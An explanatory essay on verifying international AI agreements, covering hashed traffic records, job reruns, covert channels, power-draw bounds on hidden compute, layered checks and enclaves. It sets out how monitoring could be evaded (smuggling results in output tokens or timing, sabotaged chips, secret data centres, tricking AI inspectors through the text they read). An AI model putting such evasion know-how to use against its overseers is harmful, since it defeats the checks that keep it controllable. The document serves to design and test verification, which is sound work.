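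Before the test, the host secretly loads each tube with enough bubbles that the template would bring it to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000 and the template produces 300 bubbles at one position and 450 at another, the host loads about 700 into the first tube and 550 into the second. When the tested warhead matches the template, every tube ends up at about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. If the host has replaced part of the warhead with a lighter metal and 500 bubbles form at the first position, that tube shows 1,200. Chance would seldom move the count by more than about 60, so a difference of 200 stands out.

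The preloaded numbers must vary randomly too. If the host always loaded exactly 700, the total would fluctuate only as much as a count of 300 does, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out the secret from the size of the fluctuations.

A dishonest host could load a set of tubes to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the template and which on the object under test. If one set matches the fake, it has a 1 in 2 chance of being used on the template and exposing the fraud. After five rounds with fresh tubes, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. An honest host reveals only that the objects match. A failed comparison can reveal some detail about the difference, so even an honest host needs to load the tubes carefully.

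The method can't show that the template is a real warhead. If the template and the other objects are identical fakes, they will all pass. One solution is for inspectors to choose the template themselves from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to fill its arsenal with dummies.

Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version in 2016 and used it to distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which takes a measurement with high-energy photons and masks it with a foil of secret composition. It distinguished mock warheads containing uranium from hoaxes containing lead instead. These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects, but neither involved a real warhead or an opponent trying to cheat.

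Digital zero-knowledge proofs could do something similar with records. B could prove that its shipping log contains no entry in A's slots without showing A the log or the warships in it. This would help with the dispute in which B refused to open its log for fear of exposing its navy. But the proof has the same weakness as the template. It can't reveal ships that B left out of the log, so A would still need its own radar to check for them.

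### Who does the inspecting

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, held a two-day research sprint on what its arms-control data might teach AI governance. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. It classified each mechanism by its purpose, how much access it gave, and who carried it out: the parties themselves, a body the treaty created, or an existing outside organisation.

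In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In agreements among several parties, institutions carried out the inspections in 47.4 per cent of mechanisms, which corresponds to 18 of 38. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who give the number of treaties as 33, present these figures as shares of treaties, but they are shares of mechanisms, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection counts ten times as much as a treaty with one.

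A and B are two parties, so this record suggests they would inspect each other. However, most of the best-known bilateral agreements involved the same two superpowers, each with satellites and a large intelligence service. A coalition without these might prefer inspection by an institution.

Institutions also handled most of the contentious cases, carrying out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they made up only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern makes sense because B can dismiss an accusation from A's own officers as propaganda more easily than a finding from a neutral body. Neutral AI experts may be hard to find and harder to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000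 to $3 million.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, another group at the sprint, examined whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The US-Russian treaties START I and New START scored highest, at about 59 and 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than the others, but the paper found that political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did. The superpowers had similar forces and similar reasons to demand strict checks from each other. The score of an agreement between A and B would therefore depend partly on how evenly matched they were.

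Oversight of any kind is less common than these examples suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked at 128 agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### How much checking is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground.

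Daley emphasises that no seismologist had calculated either number of visits, three or seven. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a bomb, three random visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven visits a 14 per cent chance. Better instruments could reduce the number of suspicious tremors, but each government still had to decide how much doubt it would accept.

That decision is open to manipulation. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a test ban used this possibility to argue that no ban could be verified. They assumed ideal conditions for the cheater, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument about AI, where someone can always imagine a training run too small or too scattered to detect.

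His main argument is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose A inspects B's computer records with an AI system that is good at finding violations. The system can also work out B's research schedule and the weak points in B's power supply, and A can keep the records to analyze again when it has a better system. B therefore restricts access. A's government then becomes less certain that B is complying, its domestic critics demand a stricter standard, and A asks for more access than before.

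Suppose A needs at least four visits a year (Coe and Vaynman's minimum) and B will accept up to five (their maximum), so a deal is possible. Then A acquires software that extracts more information from each visit. A now needs only three visits, but B, knowing about the software, will accept only two, so a deal is no longer possible.

Daley shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites helped produce the missile limits of the 1970s. Satellites needed no permission, so neither side could respond by reducing the number of visits. The danger is greatest when the better tool works on data that B has to hand over.

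Daley's remedy is to design each check so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and to let B audit what A collected and kept. He also wants both sides to test monitoring tools together before they take fixed positions in negotiations. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that verification can make more cooperation possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that one side can check, and groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Like Daley, they call for research that both sides trust. They acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need further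 testing. Their emphasis on specific claims fits the experience with missiles. For example, A can get a clearer answer by asking whether B's router sent a ship through a closed slot than by asking whether the router is safe.

### When one side expects the other to cheat

Some American analysts think AI arms control is a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an AI treaty and break it, while courts and public scrutiny hold the United States to its terms. They prefer to restrict China's access to chips, software and expertise. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also expects bad faith from Beijing but supports a narrow dialogue alongside pressure through export controls. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, sees conflicting aims as the main obstacle, since the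 United States wants to preserve the existing order and China and Russia want to change it.

Verification can be worth pursuing even when one side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that one side, B, will cheat whenever it would gain by doing so. Unequal openness, which worries Dodge and Hochberg, can even be a reason to demand inspections. During the Cold War, American negotiators believed that the Soviet Union could learn a great deal about an open society like the United States without sending inspectors, so they pressed for inspections, which Moscow resisted.

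Dodge and Hochberg's stronger argument is that AI gives inspectors little to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what AI systems can do, but a weaker one to a rule about ships. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.

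They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman use the same treaty to show that intrusive inspection works, since British and French officials believed their inspectors could tell whether Germany was complying. Both accounts can be true, because the victors knew about the violations but lacked the will to act on them. Better inspection would have changed little.

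Daley also concedes to the sceptics that if a coalition believes a lead of a few months in AI would give it lasting dominance, it has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A and B share that interest in the strait because both lose when it clogs, but they may not share it when it comes to developing more powerful systems.

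Even where both sides want a rule, a check that comes too late is of little use. Daley notes that if A discovers a forbidden training run only after B has trained and copied the model, the discovery gives A no warning. Spies in the 1920s had years to notice a battleship in a dockyard, but B could copy a finished model to another building in an afternoon, so A would need evidence from B's computers during the training run.

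## Recording what the other side's computers do

Coalition A wants to know whether B's computers run the router both sides agreed on, and whether they also run anything the treaty forbids. B is willing to prove that it complies, but not to show A the router's numerical weights, which A could copy, or its data, which include the positions of B's warships. Several groups have proposed ways to record what enters and leaves B's computers in a form A can't read, and to check a random sample without releasing its contents.

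### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

Some AI chips can already provide attestation, so B's chips could report what they run. But these chips raise the same problem as the devices for measuring warheads. B's government may have influence over the company that designed or made the chips, and an altered chip can sign a false report. If A supplies the chips instead, they might leak B's secrets.

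Inspecting the chips doesn't solve the problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so A could take dozens of B's chips apart and still know nothing certain about the next one. Cankaya (2026) describes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits and didn't change the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

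A and B could watch over a chip factory together, but the leading factories and designers depend on trade secrets, which their governments also want to protect. Older, simpler chips are easier to inspect. They are too slow to run advanced AI, but fast enough for much of the equipment that would monitor it.

Cankaya therefore proposes a design that doesn't need an advanced chip both sides trust. Each side does the same calculation on its own computers, and no result leaves the building until the answers match. Both sides have to trust only a few simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which uses fused strands of glass to copy the light in a fibre. Inspectors can check a splitter under a microscope, and it has no circuits where anyone could hide something.

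### From sealed records to a verdict

The records are hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different string. A good hash function also makes it impractical to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs with the same string. B can therefore give A the hash of a long file today without revealing the file, and if B later hands over an altered version, A can tell because its hash won't match.

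Cankaya published the design as a working draft to invite corrections. It works as follows:

1. B groups its AI chips into units of perhaps a few hundred. Every data cable that connects a unit to the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies traffic. A supplies the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. A splitter gives B the same signal, so B can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
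3. A stores the hashes. B stores the traffic, with a list of what each stretch of it contains.
4. Later, A picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into an isolated room in B's data centre.
5. B enters the matching traffic. The room holds at least three sets of computers: one that B trusts, one that A trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set hashes the traffic and compares the result with A's records.
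6. Each set runs the same job again from the recorded input and compares the output with the recorded output. It then checks whether the job obeyed the rules.
7. If all the sets agree, the room releases a result in a format that both sides fixed in advance. For a permitted job, this can be just the hashes that A asked about.

In the strait, B would first hand over a hash of the agreed router's weights. If A then challenges the traffic from two o'clock last Tuesday, B enters the weights, the weather report and ship positions the router received, and the timetable it sent out. The computers confirm that the weights match their hash, run the router and get the same timetable. A then knows that the agreed router could have produced the timetable from those data, without having seen the timetable or the weights. A substitute router would fail this check whenever it produced a different timetable.

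If the agreed router sends a ship into A's slot, a second run will send it there too, so running the job again doesn't show that the router behaved well. A short program can check for this by comparing the timetable with the list of slots. For vaguer rules, Cankaya suggests AI inspectors, but they can make mistakes, and B might try to trick them through the text they read.

If B can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the second run gives a different output, B may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, and the two sides need a procedure for finding out which. If the sets of computers disagree, nothing is released from the room and an investigation follows. A could abuse this by making its own computers fail on purpose, since A can learn one bit from each failure, such as whether a certain warship was at sea. The two sides therefore have to agree on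 how many faults to tolerate.

The method also requires a second run to match the first exactly. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and this can change a word in the output. Cankaya would have B log whatever determines the order, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip handled together. Cankaya reproduced the results of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, bit for bit this way.

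One reader of the draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent the results from matching. The reader later accepted Cankaya's reply that most software for running finished models is already predictable, but still doubted that this was true of training, where each step depends on the ones before. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models, which is enough for A and B's routers.

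Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise these chips. It gives them the inputs but withholds the output that B claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat B's answer and has to do the calculation.

Daley worried that A would keep whatever it collected and analyse it again with better software. In Cankaya's design, A keeps only hashes. Better software can still examine old traffic, but only inside the isolated room, where the computers can refuse to run any program unless both sides have signed it. B can't be sure that a trick that fools current software will fool later versions.

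### Hidden messages in the traffic

B can hide messages in the traffic leaving its data centre even if all of that traffic is hashed. The sender can fill in some fields in network traffic more or less freely, and can also encode information in the timing. B could use either method to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes most of this freedom. It overwrites the free fields, briefly delays messages so that it can release them on a fixed schedule, and hashes their contents.

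Some of these fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack a connection. But whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so A and B choose them together. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. After both hashes have been exchanged, the devices reveal the numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its own number before seeing the other's.

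A might also try to open sealed records by guessing. If a hash covers only one word, A can hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month, one specialised chip could try every plausible text shorter than about seven tokens. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or a hundred messages. A slot number is even easier to guess than a word, so the tap on B's router would have to hash many messages together.

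Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single standard link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at such speeds, but the complete gateway still needs a working prototype and a serious attempt to defeat it.

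The limits on hidden messages are also calculated rather than measured. The largest remaining channel is the AI's own output. If a second run leaves slight doubt about which tokens the model should have produced, B can hide about 0.1 bits in each one. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Making second runs match exactly therefore matters much more than further work on timing or failures.

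### The odds of catching a cheat

Cankaya doesn't expect to stop every forbidden job. The design assumes what the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell called a covert adversary, an opponent that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. An open attacker can try again after each failure, but a covert one has to stay hidden every time. Cheating doesn't pay for such an opponent if

p × L > G,

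where p is the probability of getting caught, L is the loss from getting caught and G is the gain from cheating.

Suppose A checks each recorded job with probability q, and a check always exposes a forbidden job. If B runs n forbidden jobs, A catches at least one of them with probability

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table uses q = 0.001. The last column shows the smallest loss that would deter B, as a multiple of the total B would gain from the forbidden jobs.

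| Forbidden jobs | Chance that A catches at least one | Loss needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 times the gain |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 times the gain |
| 693 | 50% | twice the gain |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1.05 times the gain |

Random checks therefore work well against a violation that takes thousands of jobs, such as offering a forbidden model to the public, but are almost useless against one that takes a single job, such as B sending a convoy through A's slot.

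A can also fix the number of checks instead of the rate. If one job in a thousand is forbidden, 3,000 random checks will find at least one with the same 95 per cent probability, whether B runs a million jobs a day or a billion. This limits the work of checking, but many forbidden jobs could go undetected. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. After 3,000 clean checks, A could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be 17 million requests.

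Real checks will also make mistakes. If the software detects only half of the forbidden jobs it examines, the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 falls from 95 to 78 per cent. False alarms could be a bigger problem. Checking one in a thousand of those 17 billion requests means 17 million checks a day. At one false alarm per million checks, the software would wrongly flag B 17 times a day. Readers of Cankaya's draft pointed out that a cheat could hide among such alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

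### Work that leaves no record

These odds apply only to recorded jobs. B might run a forbidden job on monitored chips and get the results out by radio, or it might have a data centre that A doesn't know about.

Cankaya would surround the monitored chips with sensors, shielding and guards to keep leaks of results below a few thousand bits per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. A could also fill the chips' spare memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. If B has overwritten some of the data to make room for another program, B can't answer, or answers late because it has to fetch the data from elsewhere. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

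Hidden work also uses electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much of it a power meter could miss. They assume that the meter is perfect and that B really did the work it declared. The total energy is then

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy per operation for each, and E₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. A knows only E and C₁. The energy per operation depends on the data and on the format in which the chip stores numbers, so many different amounts of hidden work fit the same total.

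Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chip and derived an upper bound on hidden work. They express it as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the same time using the declared number format. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the bound is approximately

β(h) = min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)].

The energy limit, 2.14h + 0.26, rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it needed. The capacity limit, 2(1 − h), falls because less of the chip is free. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where the bound is 1.16. The bound can exceed 1 because some number formats run twice as fast as the declared one.

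The upper bound of 1.16 assumes the worst case for every quantity at once, which may be impossible for a real program. In their tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. A can lower the upper bound if it knows more. Each row in the next table also includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What A knows or assumes | Most hidden work that A can't rule out |
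|---|---|
| B used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| A has run the declared work again and measured its energy | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles two sample pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was already loaded and running | 0.059 |

Running the work again helps this much only if A also knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the bound stays at about 1, and no method of reading the clock from outside is ready for use. The 0.34 also depends on an assumption about how closely A's chips match B's. Even 0.059, if it applied to 100,000 chips, would let B hide the work of 5,900, though Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that it does apply at that scale. The measurements come from a counter on the chip, whereas A would have to rely on an external meter.

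Power measurement is a useful supplement to Cankaya's records, since A already plans to rerun some of the work. It can help limit large amounts of hidden training, but it won't reveal a substitute router that uses about as much electricity as the agreed one.

### Six layers of checks

Each method has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six of them. It focuses on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

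| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a log of what they run | A may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work, and second runs confirm the declared part | Estimates are imprecise |
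| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Each layer is meant to show whether B did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether B has undeclared chips. If B cheats, it will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If a layer has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three but only a 20 per cent chance of finding undeclared chips, B will build a secret data centre, and A will have a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

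A can't use taps and meters to find a building it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI chips from the factory to the scrapyard and inspecting random samples along the way. Chips that B already owns would be harder to trace. Cankaya's design doesn't address this problem, although Cankaya agrees it is very important.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching B, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. But some of them would probably fail together. A small and loyal team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once, and taps and sensors both depend on secure computers to analyse what they record. If the six layers were only as good as three independent ones, at least one would catch B 88 per cent of the time.

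The layers can also protect each other. To sabotage a chip design, B would need help from engineers and factory staff, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Such teams could shrink as AI does more of the work, leaving fewer people who might report a breach.

These layers are designed for projects far larger than B's router or the clusters of fewer than eight chips that worried Scher. Baker and colleagues think only chip features and network taps might be precise enough for small-scale use. In the strait, A could make up for this by demanding a sealed record of every sailing order. When one of B's ships appears on A's radar, A can challenge the order behind it. B could still run a second router in secret, but it would have trouble explaining any ship that router sent out.

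### A data centre that both sides guard

Cankaya's isolated room is in B's own building. Harack and colleagues instead propose a neutral data centre that both coalitions build, maintain and guard together. B's computers would still produce sealed records as they worked, using either enclaves in the chips or separate network hardware. B would then encrypt the underlying data and send it to the neutral data centre. A would send its tests, which it could keep secret so that B couldn't prepare for them. The data centre's computers would compare the data with the records, run the tests and release only the results.

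One shared site is easier to guard than a room in every data centre, and B can't lock A out of it as easily. But B's most valuable secrets would have to leave B's buildings, which Cankaya's design forbids even for encrypted data. A single break-in could also expose data from many places.

The two proposals also deal differently with chips that one side distrusts. In Cankaya's room, each side relies on its own computers and compares results. Harack and colleagues rely on joint inspection followed by constant monitoring, although they acknowledge that nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it. A and B could combine the proposals by putting separate computers for each side in a neutral building. Cankaya leaves open whether several data centres could share one room if the two sides find a safe way to move the data.

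### Costs, timetables and missing tests

The groups' figures are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Proposal | Cost | Time | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's full design | Target: below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Target: weeks or months | The taps and isolated room as one system; memory checks between servers; cheap shielding |
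| Cankaya and colleagues' gateway | For a demonstration, less for parts than for staff | A few months for a small team | The physical device |
| Baker and colleagues' six layers | $120 billion if 4 million insecure AI chips had to be replaced | Staff-based layers at short notice, the others after more research | Chip features, taps and sensors against a determined state |
| Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre | Cost of the network hardware at scale unknown | Perhaps several months for monitoring devices, a few years for the whole scheme | The data centre and the network hardware that would supply its records |

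The figures from Cankaya and colleagues are requirements, and they don't show that the design can meet them. Storage, at least, looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues worked out a deliberately wasteful case in which 100,000 chips send every token as a separate message. A year of traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

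Network taps already work on a large scale in finance. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. But the exchange was monitoring its own network, so it didn't have to convince a hostile government that the devices were safe. Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months also assumes a focused effort, and installation could take much longer. According to Baker and colleagues, precise monitoring might need a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

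Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having expert attackers try to defeat the equipment, and only then mass-producing it. A pilot can be very small. Cankaya and colleagues say one AI server, one gateway and one checking server would be enough to demonstrate their device. A and B could run such a trial with a single router and harmless data, and each could have its best hackers attack the other side's equipment.

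## Joint computation in a sealed environment

The isolated room that Cankaya proposed is for checking what B's computers did last week. A and B also need answers about the next few hours, such as whether one of A's tankers is about to cross the path of one of B's warships. Neither side will tell the other where its warships are going, but both might tell a machine if they were sure it would reveal only the answer to that question.

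Chip makers sell enclaves for this kind of problem. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so even someone who owns the computer and controls its operating system shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia.

### A session from start to finish

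*Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out how two organisations can share one enclave without showing each other their data. For A and B, a session would run as follows:

1. Both sides read the program and approve it. They can try it out on invented data first.
2. One side, or a third party, starts the enclave and loads the program.
3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware takes a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash and the number together, using a secret key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer.
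4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it read. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. Each side encrypts its data so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them in.
6. The program runs and releases one answer in a fixed format.
7. The enclave erases its memory and shuts down.

Steps 3 and 4 are the attestation. The signed report is σ = Sign_k(Hash(program), r), where k is the secret key and r is the random number. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to cheat such a check 210 times by changing the program, the report or the answer, and the check detected every attempt. Their software ran 25 to 38 per cent slower inside the enclave, a delay that would hardly matter on a ship.

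Only the host can switch the enclave off. If B is the host, it could wait for its own copy of the answer and cut the power before A's copy goes out. A and B could agree to treat a missing answer as a conflict, so that both ships wait.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that enclaves let programs promise to forget what they learn, a promise people can't keep. If one of A's generals toured B's naval base to judge its strength before a negotiation, the general would come home knowing where the guns were. A program could study the same facts inside an enclave, negotiate, and output only the deal. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe needs such hardware.

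Forgetting can even benefit the side that forgets. Suppose A hires out a tug to B today and again tomorrow. The most B would pay is the same on both days, and A thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If A remembers that B accepted today's price, it will charge more tomorrow, so B may refuse a price today that it would otherwise accept. In equilibrium, A charges 30 today, then 60 tomorrow if B accepted and 30 if it refused, and earns an average total of 45 over the two days. If B knows that A will forget, A can charge 50 each day and earn an average total of 50.

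### What the answers give away

In the strait, each side enters its ships' planned routes for the next six hours, warships included. The program checks whether any two ships would come within a mile of each other and releases a single word, "conflict" or "clear". If there is a conflict, the two sides change a route and try again.

Even if the enclave works perfectly, A learns something from each answer. Suppose B has a warship at anchor and, as far as A knows, it could be in any of 1,024 squares. If A enters an invented fleet whose routes cover half the squares, A learns which half contains the warship. Ten such answers are enough to find the exact square, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If A can enter only one route of 32 squares at a time, the search is slower, but A still needs only about 16 answers on average to find the 32-square strip that contains the ship.

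B takes part in every session, so it can count the questions and stop at a limit. But if the two routers check their plans 200 times a day, they reach ten answers in little more than an hour. A better defence is to make it risky for A to invent routes. The enclave could give B a hash of every route that A enters. A later session could then compare a sample of those routes with B's radar records, and A would have to explain any that no fleet had sailed.

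Another defence is to make the answers less exact. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot in which an enclave combined figures from two sites, added a random error to each total and hid any result below 5. The size of the error depends on a parameter, ε, which the pilot set to 1. At that setting, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. This limit multiplies with each answer, so after ten answers it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives hardly any protection.

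Blurred answers are accurate enough for estimating how many ships will use the strait next week, but not for collision warnings, because a yes-or-no answer with the same protection would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

The program's requests can also give secrets away. Forough and colleagues warn that an enclave around one component doesn't automatically protect the services it uses. If the program looks up the weather along B's secret route, the request reveals the route to the weather service. The enclave also can't verify that B has entered all its ships. This matters less than usual for collision warnings, since B would put any ship it left out at risk.

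### Selling a secret to someone who could steal it

Suppose B's oceanographers have found a new way to predict the strait's currents. The method is worth 40 if B keeps it to itself and 100 if A invests in it. A won't pay for a method it hasn't seen, but once A has seen it, A can use it without paying. B therefore says nothing, and the two sides lose the other 60. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

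Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose that both sides send AI agents into an enclave to make the deal. The name combines AI with NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. The agents proceed as follows:

1. A gives its agent a budget, and B gives its agent the method.
2. B's agent shows the whole method to A's agent, which assesses it.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the method to A and the payment to B. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

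| | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| B discloses nothing | 40 | 0 |
| B discloses the method and A takes it | 0 | 100 |
| Both send agents into the enclave | 70 | 30 |

The agents split the value added by the deal equally. Here the deal adds 60, so B gets the 40 it could get alone plus 30. In general, B's share of the total value is (1 + α)/2, where α is the fraction B could get alone. B now does best by telling its agent everything, because A can't take the method without paying and fuller disclosure raises the price.

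B could instead publish zero-knowledge proofs of what the method can do. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which proofs to ask for. Someone who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and end up with an elephant. A's agent avoids this problem by examining the product itself.

The agents don't have to be perfect. In one example, the value is equally likely to be anything up to 100, the seller is due 60 per cent of it, and the buyer's agent misjudges the price by a random amount in either direction. The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low. Without a budget, the buyer stops profiting on average once the errors can reach 40. With a budget that limits the payment to 60, the buyer stops profiting once they can reach 60. But the model assumes that the errors average out to zero. B might write its description of the method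 to make A's agent overpay every time, and then only the budget would protect A.

The model also leaves out how a hostile buyer might use what it buys. If A could use the current forecasts to hide submarines, B might refuse to sell them at any price.

### How valuable a secret can be

So far, nobody could break the enclave. To allow for break-ins, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that any k of them can recover it together but a smaller group learns nothing. If k providers conspire to steal a secret worth ω, each gets ω/k if they escape detection and loses C if they don't. With a detection probability of p, conspiring doesn't pay as long as

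(1 − p)ω/k ≤ pC.

In their example, three of five providers would have to conspire, p is 4.4 per cent, and C is $7.5 billion, a rough estimate of what a provider would lose if its enclave business collapsed. With these values, the scheme can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that a conspiracy is easier to detect than separate break-ins. Without that assumption, p would fall to 1.5 per cent and the limit to about $340 million.

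The penalty is a bigger problem for A and B. A cloud company may fear losing its customers, but a government that orders the company to open an enclave can compensate it. Five companies under the same government might therefore offer little more protection than one.

Dividing the secret also makes it harder to inspect. A's agent has to read the whole method, so the enclaves must either reassemble it in one place, where a single break-in would expose it, or compute on the separate pieces, which is much slower.

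If a secret is worth more than the limit, B can sell part of it. Suppose the enclaves can safely hold 60 of the 100. B sells that part for 42 and keeps the rest, which is worth 16 to it, for a total of 58. A gains 18, so both do better than with no deal. This works only if the method can be split, and half a forecasting method may be worth nothing.

### A model as the trusted third party

A short program can compare routes, but it can't judge whether B's secret naval exercise would disrupt A's fishing season. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such questions to an AI model that both sides trust. The two sides agree in advance on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. In one example, a model reads a company's code and gives a regulator only a YES or NO on whether the company stores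 private data dangerously. In another, rival research groups learn whether their projects overlap without describing them to each other.

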